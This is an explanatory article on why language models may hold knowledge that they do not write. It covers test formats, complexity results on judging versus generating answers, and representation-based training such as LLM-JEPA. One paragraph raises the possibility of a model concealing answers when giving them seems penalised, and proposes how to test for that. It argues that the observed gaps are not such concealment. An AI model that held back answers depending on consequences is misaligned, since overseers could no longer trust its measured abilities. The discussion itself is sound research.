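# What language models know but do not generate, and how to test for it

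## How language models are trained and tested, and what it could mean to know without generating

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies one small piece of text at a time, repeating the calculation for each piece. People mostly judge models by the text they produce, and credit a model with knowing the answer to a question only if it writes the right answer.

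That rule is convenient but sometimes misleading. A model may answer a question with the wrong name and still accept the right one when someone suggests it. In other cases, the model never writes the right name, but measurements inside the model distinguish it from the wrong ones. Whether such a model "knows" the answer depends on what we mean by knowing. To address that question, it helps to understand roughly where the model's text comes from.

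### From a text to its next word

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model starts with a list of numbers for each input token and passes it through a stack of layers. Small models may have a dozen layers, and some large ones have more than a hundred. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the list. The list for one position in the text at one layer is called a hidden state. By the top layer, the hidden state at the last position can carry information about the whole passage.

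The unembedding, a matrix with one row per token, then turns this last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the hidden state is (1.0, 0.5) and a token's row is (2.0, 1.0), so the token scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary holds only "cat", "ball" and "car". Their scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

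A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "cat". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "car" comes up about one time in ten. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation starts again. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of just twenty tokens, so any batch of written answers covers a tiny fraction of the strings to which the model assigns some probability.

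### Training

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In this stage, pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token on the basis of the tokens before it. The sum runs over all positions. For the next token after "The dog chased", with natural logarithms:

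- if the training text continues with "cat", the loss is −log 0.659 ≈ 0.42
- if it continues with "car", the loss is −log 0.099 ≈ 2.31

The second case changes the parameters more, making "car" more probable in that setting. The model does not generate any text during this stage. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, whichever token it would have picked.

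Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same loss to a much smaller set of example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs and the training rewards some over others, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as optimising the model over its own outputs. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a program that checks mathematical answers against known solutions and runs the model's code on test cases, rewarding code only if it passes all of them. Every stage of this standard sequence scores only text, whether someone supplied it or the model wrote it, so training changes hidden states only as a means to better scores on text.

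### Five ways to test one fact

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the fact that George Washington was the first president of the United States to illustrate several formats for questioning a model.

In the most common test, the model writes an answer after a prompt containing the question and the word "Answer", and a person or program marks it. This is a generation test, and it requires recall because the prompt shows no candidate answers. Marking has to allow for different wordings, since "Washington" and "George Washington" both deserve credit. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that a strict comparison of strings accepted only about a fifth of the correct answers to questions about who is married to whom. The decoding method can also affect the result. Greedy decoding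 picks the most probable token at each step, which can produce an answer that is less probable as a whole than one it passed over.

A multiple-choice test swaps recall for recognition. The version in Kadavath and colleagues lists Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson behind the letters A to C, and the tester compares the probabilities of the three letters. A model could get this right by elimination. When the researchers replaced the last option in such questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that the models had been weighing options against each other more than judging each on its merits. (They also turned out to be biased against choosing "none of the above", so the drop probably overstates the point.)

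To measure string probability, the tester supplies the answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token in turn. Suppose the model gives "George" a probability of 0.6 after the question, and "Washington" 0.9 after "George". The string then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and at temperature 1 about 54 in 100 sampled answers would begin with those words. This test therefore measures the same tendencies as the written answer, but in finer detail. A model that spreads its probability over several correct phrasings may assign a low probability to each. A longer string can also never be more probable than its opening, so some researchers average over the length of the answer.

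Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a test that puts a proposed answer into the prompt and asks the model whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token that stands for "True". Like multiple choice, P(True) tests recognition, but it does not require rival answers in the prompt. When the prompt included a few solved examples, their largest model's own answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without such examples, the scores were mostly near 0.5.

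The fifth test uses a probe, a small classifier trained on question-and-answer pairs marked right or wrong. The probe then uses the unchanged model's hidden state to estimate whether "George Washington" correctly answers the question.

All five should agree on Washington, but they can differ on obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. They asked the model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same model name, B58.

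| Proposed answer | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (accepted as correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

When asked to write an answer, the model usually writes "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in a thousand samples. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" first but ties it with "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Its highest score is still below one half, so it would reject every answer if used for yes-or-no verdicts, even though it ranks them correctly. Gekhman and colleagues call this kind of advantage hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that shows up when answers are scored from the model's hidden states but not when they are scored from its outputs. This single example shows that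 the tests can disagree, but not how often they do.

### Decodable, expressible, used

Saying that Gemma "knows" who makes the bus could mean that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the model's hidden states. It could also mean that the model can express the information, so that some ordinary prompt gets it to write the answer, choose the answer's letter in a multiple-choice question, or judge the answer correct. Or it could mean that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it in the hidden states would change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

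A probe may decode information from a model's hidden state that does not affect the model's output. Imagine a hidden state of two numbers, where the second records perfectly whether an answer is correct, and an unembedding matrix in which the second entry of every row is zero. A probe could read the second number without error, yet changing it would not affect any token's score. Real unembeddings are unlikely to have such a column of zeros, but a middle layer can easily hold information that later layers don't use. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of concepts, treats probing as a direct measure of competence. That stronger reading of probing results is hard to accept, because a probe shows what can be decoded but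 not what the model does with it.

A model may also use information without expressing it. For example, it may reliably give grammatical sentences more probability than ungrammatical ones but do badly when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better. A model may also fail to express something under one prompt and succeed under another, so a claim that it cannot express something applies only to the prompts people have tried. None of the five tests shows whether a model uses information, because none of them changes anything inside the model.

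A gap between these claims also does not imply that the model is concealing anything. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish several more ordinary explanations. The test may require a skill besides the one of interest, such as replying in a set format. The model may also lack the computation it needs. They describe an experimental model that can run its internal steps more or fewer times before answering. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". With the same parameters, the model favoured "jars" when it ran few steps and "glow sticks" when it ran more. Two mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Small models trained on clock-style addition had already learned a general method while memorised answers were still worsening their test results.

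Gekhman and colleagues likewise attribute the differences they found between models to probable differences in training data, training methods or architecture. Evidence for concealment would show that a model's failure to give an answer depends on the consequences of giving it, for instance if the answer disappears only when the prompt suggests a penalty. An answer being too improbable to appear in a thousand samples is not evidence of concealment.

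### Comparisons with people

Researchers often explain these gaps by comparing them to similar gaps in people. The oldest comparison comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it. The usual explanation is that the sentence exceeds people's working memory, even though they know the grammar.

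Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard, and competence is the computational capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. They object that people apply the distinction to models in only one direction, doubting that successes show competence but accepting failures as evidence that it is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case of failure despite competence, from a test of whether a model tracks another person's mistaken belief. A model that had only been pretrained could not reply in the required format, but the probabilities it gave to alternative endings showed the relevant ability.

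*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) disputes the transfer. It argues that current models give no reason to expect a split between competence and performance like the human one, since more time or working memory would not change how they handle nested sentences. The glow-stick model shows that extra computation can change an answer, though on a different task and in an unusual design. A study by Andrew Lampinen, which Millière and Rathkopf discuss, is more relevant. Earlier work had found that people did better than models on verb agreement in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When models were given a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. Test conditions therefore evidently affect how well models do, even if the limit is not one of memory. It is harder to decide what counts as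 "ideal conditions". Allowing a few examples in a prompt seems fair, but if a separately trained probe is also allowed, some of the competence may belong to the probe.

Knowing without generating also resembles the gap between comprehension and production in people, who understand words that they fail to find when speaking. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, report that a single language network in the human brain supports both. A language model also uses the same layers to process a question and generate a reply. The gap may therefore come from the task rather than from separate stores of words, since approving a word that is already given is easier than finding it among everything one might say.

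The closest match to the Volvo case is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but feels sure of knowing it, and can often give its first letter. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this parallel for facts that a model can complete in text like the text it learned them from, but cannot reliably give in answer to questions. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not give directly. The comparison is useful because it suggests a testable prediction: if a failure is one of access, cues and extra effort should help. It is not evidence that a model has anything like the feeling of being close to an answer. It also does not establish that reasoning helps models in the same way it helps people, since a model that reasons its way to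 a name may have inferred it instead of retrieving it.

The psychologist Endel Tulving and his colleagues found that people sometimes fail to recognise a word they have studied and then recall it when given the right cue, so recognition is not simply an easier form of recall. A language model might likewise reject a correct answer when shown it but write that answer under another prompt. Failing a recognition test is therefore no better proof that a model doesn't know the answer than failing to write it.

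## Theory: when judging an answer is possible and producing one is not

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors from 8051 alone takes a search. Someone who divides by the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, fails 22 times before reaching 83. Writing 8051 as 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) is quicker, but this method depends on the factors being close together. For two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each, multiplying is still quick, but no known method finds the factors from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, though nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist.

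Computer scientists have studied a similar gap in learning. They have shown that a program can learn from examples to judge answers but not to produce them, provided that certain unproved assumptions hold, such as that factoring is difficult.

### Generators and evaluators

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, considered a hidden source that emits strings of n bits, some more often than others. A learning algorithm sees a batch of these strings and has to build a model of the source. The model can take either of two forms. A generator turns random bits into new strings, with roughly the frequencies of the source. An evaluator takes any string and returns roughly the probability that the source would emit it. Learning counts as efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in n and in the accuracy and confidence required.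 The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(D‖D̂) = Σ D[y] log(D[y] / D̂[y])

Here D[y] is the true probability of string y, D̂[y] is the model's, and the sum runs over all strings. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match. It equals the model's average pretraining loss minus the lowest possible loss.

With unlimited computing power, one can turn a generator into an evaluator or an evaluator into a generator. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains that one can evaluate a string by running the generator on every possible random input and counting how often the string comes out. For a generator that uses 100 random bits, this takes about 10^30 runs.

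Kearns and colleagues showed that sometimes there is no practical way to avoid such counting. For example, a source might flip three hidden coins, a, b and c, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. It outputs two bits: the first is 1 if a or b is 1, and the second is 1 if b or c is 1. Generating an output takes only three coin flips. Finding the probability of the output 11 by counting means checking all eight ways the coins can land. Five of them give 11, so the probability is 5/8. With 300 coins, there are 2^300 ways. Kearns and colleagues proved that when each output bit can depend on up to three coins, computing these probabilities is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. No evaluator of reasonable size exists for such sources unless small circuits can solve every counting problem of this kind (formally, unless #P ⊆ P/poly), which most theorists doubt.

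A generator for the same sources is easy to learn, because the frequencies of zeros show how many coins the output bits depend on and share. An output bit that depends on k coins is 0 with probability 1/2^k. In the small example, each bit is 0 a quarter of the time, so each depends on two coins. Both are 0 an eighth of the time, so they depend on three coins in total and must share one. Once an algorithm has computed these dependencies, it can flip its own coins and reproduce the source exactly.

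### When evaluating is easy and generating is not

Naor proved in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) that judging an outcome can also be easier than producing one. In Naor's construction, as Tewari describes it, anyone can compute the probability of an outcome from public information, but producing new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without a secret key.

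Digital signatures give a simple way to follow the idea step by step:

1. The source creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key produces a signature for any message, and the public key lets anyone check it. Assume that each message has exactly one valid signature.
2. To emit an example, the source picks an n-bit message at random, signs it, and outputs the public key, the message and the signature.
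3. The learning algorithm copies the public key from its first example. Its evaluator can now check the signature in any proposed string, returning 1/2^n if it is valid and 0 if it is not. These probabilities are exactly right.
4. A generator would need valid signatures for new messages. Repeating old examples won't do: with n = 100, a million examples cover less than one message in 10^24. Signing a new message without the secret key is forgery, which a secure scheme makes infeasible.

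The source itself generates these strings easily, because it holds the secret key. The difficulty lies in learning to generate them from examples.

Producing a question and its answer together can be much easier than answering a question that somebody else has chosen. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used cryptographic scheme, the public key is 8051, and s is a valid signature for message m if s⁵ leaves remainder m when divided by 8051. For example, 10 is a valid signature for 3388, because 10⁵ = 12 × 8051 + 3388. Someone who knows the factors of 8051, which are 83 and 97, can work back from 3388 to 10, but at realistic sizes nobody knows a fast way to do this without the factors. However, a forger can start with the signature 10, compute 3388, and present the two as a signed message. Practical schemes prevent this by signing a scrambled digest of the message, so a forger who starts from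 a signature would have to find a message with the matching digest.

In *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (2020), Sweke, Seifert and colleagues call learning to evaluate and learning to generate incomparable, because neither ability implies the other.

Signatures also limit what an algorithm can learn to generate from more ordinary sources. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) studies algorithms that see random solutions of an unknown logical formula and must learn to generate more. If certain signature schemes are secure, no efficient algorithm can do this for several simple types of formula, even though efficient algorithms can learn to classify random strings as solutions or non-solutions.

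This is partly because classification can be a very lenient test. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and only two of them, (83, 97) and (97, 83), multiply to 8051. A judge that rejects every pair is right 99.98% of the time but doesn't help find the factors. A judge that accepts both correct pairs and just 1% of the others accepts about 81 wrong pairs, so a random pick from the pairs it accepts is right only about 2% of the time. High accuracy at judging answers therefore means little unless we know which wrong answers the test included.

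In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) construct a class of sources for which efficient algorithms can find a rule that fits any set of labelled examples, and can sample strings that any given rule accepts. Learning to generate from valid examples alone is still infeasible, again assuming secure signatures. A rule that fits every valid example may also accept a far larger set of invalid strings, and a generator built on it would then produce mostly errors.

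### What Xiao's theorem relates

An evaluator judges how probable a string is, not whether it is good or correct. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) deals with judgements of whether something is good or correct. Learning to appreciate means, for example, learning to predict whether Alice will like a new piece of music from pieces labelled with whether she likes them. Learning to create means using pieces by Beethoven to build a program that composes with nearly the same distribution.

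Xiao proved that if some class of judgements is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, then there is a class of sources from which no efficient algorithm can learn to create. In practice, this means that an algorithm that could learn to create from every source of modest complexity could also be used to learn to judge. The class of sources may be richer than the class of judgements, so the theorem does not compare judging and creating within one domain, and it does not imply that a competent judge exists wherever creation fails.

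The conversion starts by giving the creating algorithm labelled examples, from which it builds a program that produces items with their labels. This program can't yet judge an item it is given, because it picks the items itself. But an algorithm this powerful could also be used to run programs backwards. Given a new item, one can search for random inputs that would have made the program produce it, then read the label produced with the item.

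The theorem covers only judgements about items that an efficient program could have supplied. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) shows how much this restriction can matter. It describes tasks that need a modest number of examples when a small program supplies the items, and exponentially many when a somewhat larger one does.

Within a single domain, Xiao found cases where creating is the easier task. One example is deciding whether a number is a square modulo 77, meaning that it is the remainder of some square after division by 77. Labelled examples are easy to produce: squaring 5 gives 25, which is a square, and subtracting 25 from 77 gives 52, which is not. This method works because the prime factors of 77, which are 7 and 11, each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Using it requires knowing that the factors have this form, but not what they are. For a large number with secret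 factors of the same form, anyone can still produce correctly labelled examples this way, but nobody knows an efficient method for labelling a number like 52 that someone else supplies. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) gives a similar result under another cryptographic assumption, with functions that are hard to learn even though matching pairs of inputs and outputs are easy to generate.

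Kearns and colleagues used the same arithmetic to construct a source that emits squares and non-squares in some unknown proportion. A program can imitate the source by storing a sample of its output and multiplying the stored numbers by random squares. This turns squares into new squares and non-squares into new non-squares, so the program's output has almost the right proportion of each, even though the program cannot identify which numbers are squares.

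### What carries over to language models

A language model that writes one token at a time is both a generator and an evaluator, since it can sample strings and compute their probabilities. At temperature 1, the samples and the probabilities come from the same distribution, so the results of Kearns and colleagues and of Naor, which separate generators from evaluators, do not apply directly to such a model.

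The gap also appears between p(answer | question), the string probability of the answer, and p(correct | question, answer), the probability that a proposed answer is right, which P(True) is meant to estimate. Suppose a model is asked for the prime factors of 8051 and treats each number as one token. It has to assign a probability to "83" before the text contains any sign that 83 is a factor. It might give "83" a probability of 0.02 and then give "97" a probability of 0.95, since it can now find the second factor by dividing 8051 by 83. The correct answer (ignoring the multiplication sign) then has a string probability of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. If the prompt already contains both factors, the same model only has to multiply them to check the answer, and it might give "True" a probability of 0.99.

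Supplying the answer and measuring its string probability therefore still tests recall rather than recognition, because an answer that is hard for the model to produce also has a low string probability.

Digital signatures make this argument stricter. If a model gave the correct signature a high probability after each new message, sampling from it would forge signatures. If the scheme is secure, no feasible amount of training on signed messages can produce such a model. But a model could still learn to check a signature it is shown. Theory does not establish whether any particular model has learned to do this, or whether a single pass through its layers is enough for the arithmetic involved.

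A model that judges answers well can sometimes use that ability to answer better. If a correct answer has a string probability of 0.019, it turns up about once in 53 samples, and a reliable judge could pick it out. Writing out a search before answering also helps, and makes 8051 easy to factor. Neither approach helps with factoring a 600-digit number, or with any answer too improbable to turn up among the samples.

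### Computed answers and looked-up facts

The argument is strongest when the question and the proposed answer contain everything needed for the check. A model that has never encountered 8051 can still check its proposed factors by multiplying them. The same is true of a completed sudoku, or a proof in which every step follows a stated rule.

Naming the company that makes the Volvo B58 is different, because "Volvo Buses" may sound plausible, but no calculation on the question and the name can establish that it is right. Judging the answer requires the same stored association as producing it. A reliable judge could also be turned into a producer with little computation. If there are 500 candidate manufacturers, 500 checks find the right one, whereas there are more than 10^297 primes of 300 digits to try. The judge would have to be very reliable, since wrongly accepting 1% of the candidates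 would leave about five wrong names alongside the right one. Complexity theory thus gives no reason why recalling a simple fact should be infeasible when recognizing it succeeds, so measured gaps between the two need another explanation, such as how training stored the association or which cues retrieve it.

Some factual questions fall between these cases. Suppose a model is asked for a novelist who was born in Dublin and died in Zurich. It can check "James Joyce" by recalling where Joyce was born and where he died. To find the name, it needs associations that lead from the places to the person, or else it has to go through novelists one by one. Here judging and producing use the same facts in different directions, so a model could know everything it needs to approve the answer and still have no direct way to find it.

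## What training on text rewards, and what training on representations changes

Complexity theory doesn't explain why a model might be able to pick out the maker of a bus but not write the name. This may happen because developers both train and test models on text, so neither step detects knowledge that a model has but doesn't write.

### From the training loss to the benchmark

The training loss depends only on token probabilities, so two models that predict the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their hidden states are very different. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, describes building such a pair by applying any invertible matrix to the last hidden states and its inverse to the unembedding. For example, doubling every number in the hidden states and halving every number in the unembedding leaves all the scores unchanged.

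Most benchmarks score the output too. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) notes that pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation of language models all rely on reconstructing or generating text. This makes it hard, the paper adds, to introduce training methods that work on representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for its inputs. Earlier models were trained to produce useful representations of sentences, but they could not write, which ruled them out for many tests and uses. The training loss may not have shaped the benchmarks, however, since people mostly want models that write, and that would explain both.

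A generation test therefore measures only what reaches the output. A model that internally distinguishes Volvo Buses from BMW but writes "BMW" scores zero, the same as a model with no trace of the right answer. Even trivial failures can hide knowledge. Huang and colleagues trained a model from scratch to turn descriptions into search patterns, but it did not reliably learn to stop at the end of a pattern. An exact comparison would have rejected every correct pattern followed by extra text. They instead accepted any output that began with the right pattern, and about 54% passed.

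All this shows that generation tests would miss unexpressed knowledge, but not that models have any.

### Why a model would learn something it does not write

The main objection is that training rewards anything that helps predict text. If knowing who makes the bus lowers the loss, training should lead the model to use that knowledge in its output. Otherwise, training does nothing to make the model learn it.

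This objection does not account for the loss being a sum over many different contexts. Suppose the training text mentions the Volvo B58 only in lists of bus models under the heading "Volvo Buses". Associating the two lowers the loss on those lists. But the question of who produces the B58 may never appear in the text, while BMW's engine of the same name may appear thousands of times. Training then does not directly reward making "Volvo Buses" a probable answer to that question, even though the model has stored the association. Controlled experiments with invented facts can test whether this happens.

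The objection still limits what we should expect to find, because training does little to instill knowledge that would not help a model predict some kind of text. Hidden knowledge is more likely to be something that helped the model predict one kind of text but does not appear in another.

### A number that the unembedding ignores

A very small model shows how training treats information that the unembedding ignores. Its vocabulary consists of "yes" and "no", and its last hidden state has three numbers. The unembedding has these rows:

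- "yes": (1, 0, 0)
- "no": (0, 1, 0)

Someone asks the model whether a proposed answer to a question is right. The third number in the hidden state is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

| Proposed answer | Hidden state | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Wrong | (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |

The model rates both answers as true with equal confidence, so its written replies and P(True) scores can't distinguish them, but a probe that reads the sign of the third number does so perfectly.

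The loss does not directly push the third number up or down. When the correct token is "yes", the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is (−0.269, 0.269, 0), so training would raise the first number, lower the second, and leave the third unchanged.

However, training on questions of this kind would remove this blind spot. If half the proposed answers are right, the average gradient is −0.5 for the third entry of the "yes" row and +0.5 for the third entry of the "no" row. The next training step would make the "yes" entry positive and the "no" entry negative, so the model would start to use the information. The blind spot lasts only if the training text rarely contains cases where reading the third number would help, the same condition as in the answer to the objection above.

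Hong proves a general version. If one part of the hidden state contains everything needed for the best possible prediction of the next token, and the unembedding ignores the rest, then the model's token loss is as low as it can be, whatever the ignored part contains. The ignored part can start to matter if a system feeds the hidden state back into the model for several steps without writing any text, as some recent reasoning systems do. In Hong's example, the ignored part drifts at random, and the expected squared error in predicting it is eight times as large after eight such steps as after one.

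### Why real models have weak spots instead

With two tokens and three numbers, some blind directions are unavoidable. Only the difference between the two scores affects the probabilities, so adding 5 to both of the first two numbers also changes nothing. Real models have the opposite proportions. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. A change to the hidden state would be invisible only if it altered all 128,000 scores by exactly the same amount, which is very unlikely with so few numbers to adjust. (Many models do rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before the unembedding, which hides its overall length.)

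But the unembedding may give some directions much less weight than others. In the toy model, suppose the third entries of the two rows are 0.01 and −0.01 instead of zero. The probability of "yes" is now 0.735 for a right answer and 0.727 for a wrong one. Greedy decoding still outputs "yes" for both, and detecting the difference would take thousands of samples. A probe can give the third number more weight.

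Sengupta (2026), in *Representation Without Reward*, uses a formula for how strongly the unembedding reads a direction. If W is the unembedding and v is a small change to the hidden state, the score of token y changes by (Wv)_y. The resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately:

KL ≈ ½ Var[(Wv)_y]

The variance is over tokens drawn with the model's own probabilities. It is zero when every score changes by the same amount, and small when only the scores of very improbable tokens change.

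Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NITP* that next-token training constrains a hidden state mainly along the direction of the correct token's row in the output matrix, and leaves many other directions nearly free. During standard training, their models' last hidden states grew more alike and varied along fewer directions. This fits the idea that a model's representations of text can differ greatly with little effect on the loss. It does not show that the nearly free directions hold any knowledge, and hidden states that grow more alike may have lost information.

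Earlier layers have more room than the last for information that doesn't help predict the next token. The last layer's hidden state serves only to predict that token, but the hidden states below it also feed the calculations at later positions. After reading "Paris" in "Paris is", a model may store the fact that the city is in France. This hardly helps it predict "is", but the loss on later tokens rewards it for keeping the information available. Whether later layers use it depends on the text that follows, so a probe on a middle layer can find much that has no effect on the current output.

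### Predicting a representation instead of the text

If scoring only text leaves hidden states loosely constrained, an obvious remedy is to score the hidden states too. Yann LeCun, a coauthor of *LLM-JEPA*, proposed an architecture based on this idea in 2022, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts a representation of the missing part of an input instead of the missing part itself. If a patch of grass is hidden in a photograph, for example, the model doesn't have to predict every blade.

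*From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes three components. A context encoder turns the visible part into a representation, and a target encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then tries to get from one to the other. In the standard version for images, the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target:

L = ‖g(f(context), position) − target‖²

Here f is the context encoder and g is the predictor. Training can collapse, meaning that both encoders output the same numbers for every input, which makes the loss zero but the representations useless. Hong shows that the best next-token predictor built on a constant representation can only output the overall frequencies of the tokens. JEPAs usually guard against collapse by updating the target encoder only as a slow-moving average of the context encoder, so that training can't directly adjust the targets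 to make them easier to predict.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that text makes collapse more likely because several words can often plausibly fill the same gap in a sentence. Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally likely to complete "The doctor said the news was ___", and the target encoder represents them as 1 and −1. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which represents neither word and leaves an error of 1 whichever word is correct. A next-token model can avoid this problem by giving each word a probability of one half. The JEPA can reach zero error only if the encoder gives both words the same representation, which removes the distinction it was supposed to learn.

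To test this, Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 sentences. The image model's representations stayed varied, but the text model's collapsed. Five runs on different samples of sentences showed the same pattern. The runs were short and used a single training recipe, and Dinh and Vo do not conclude that predicting representations can never work for language.

### LLM-JEPA

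Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the usual text loss and adding a JEPA term to it. Their method needs pairs of texts that express the same thing, such as the description "lines containing the word dog" and a search pattern (a regular expression) that finds those lines. They call the two sides Text and Code:

L = Σ L_LLM(Text₁…Text_{ℓ−1}, Text_ℓ) + λ · d(Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code))

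- L_LLM is the ordinary next-token loss, summed over positions ℓ.
- Enc is the model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of a text. The model processes Text and Code separately for this purpose, so that neither can influence the other's hidden state.
- Pred is the prediction of Code's representation. To make it, the same model processes up to four extra tokens placed after Text. With no extra tokens, the prediction is just Enc(Text).
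- d is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
- λ sets the weight of the JEPA term.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several small models with and without the JEPA term. They tested the models on writing search patterns (SYNTH), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answering factual questions (NQ-Open).

| Model | Test | Text loss only | With JEPA term |
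|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SYNTH | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SYNTH | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| OpenELM 1.1B | SYNTH | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | SYNTH | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NQ-Open | 20.1% | 21.6% |

They also tracked the JEPA term while training on the text loss alone, and it did not fall, so next-token training does not by itself bring the two representations together. Adding the JEPA term to training hardly changed the text loss, but accuracy in this comparison rose from 52% to 71%. Models with nearly the same text loss can therefore differ a great deal in what they write. This may be because the loss measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, while a model writing an answer has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

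The JEPA term cannot replace the text loss. When Huang and colleagues trained on the JEPA term alone, the model's outputs were empty.

LLM-JEPA seems to have improved the SYNTH results mainly by teaching the model when to stop, rather than by bringing more of its knowledge into the output. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.2 1B and sorted the errors on 2,000 test questions. Ordinary fine-tuning left about 889 errors on average, and in about 718 of them the model had written too many tokens. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of these overlong answers, but only 21% of the answers that had the right length and the wrong content. More than nine in ten of its corrections were therefore to overlong answers.

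Pu and colleagues also found that LLM-JEPA kept making errors after its JEPA term stopped improving, even on questions where the two representations pointed in almost the same direction. Training the model again on stored earlier examples raised its accuracy from 69% to 84% with the same amount of computation. Most of that gain again came from overlong answers.

### An audit of 22 objectives

Sengupta tested more broadly whether changing hidden states improves what a model writes, adding 22 objectives, one at a time, to the fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B on SYNTH and on TURK, a harder version of SYNTH whose descriptions people had reworded. Some objectives smoothed the path that the hidden state takes from token to token, some spread the hidden states out more evenly, and some rewarded predicting one part of an answer's representation from another. Most comparisons used three training runs,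 and nearly all used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

Most objectives made little difference to accuracy, though one of the smoothing objectives cut it to about 2% on TURK. The best objective on TURK raised it from 50.7% to 53.2%. Sengupta concludes that no gain survives a correction for the number of tests, but whether this one does depends on how the tests are counted. A test that pairs runs with the same random seed gives a p-value of 0.003. This passes if the study's threshold of 0.10 is divided among 22 objectives, which gives 0.0045, but fails if both datasets are counted, which halves the threshold. An unpaired test gives 0.16. New runs of the same comparison showed a gain of 2.0 points, with a paired p-value of 0.09. A small real improvement is possible, but three runs at a time are too few to confirm or rule it out.

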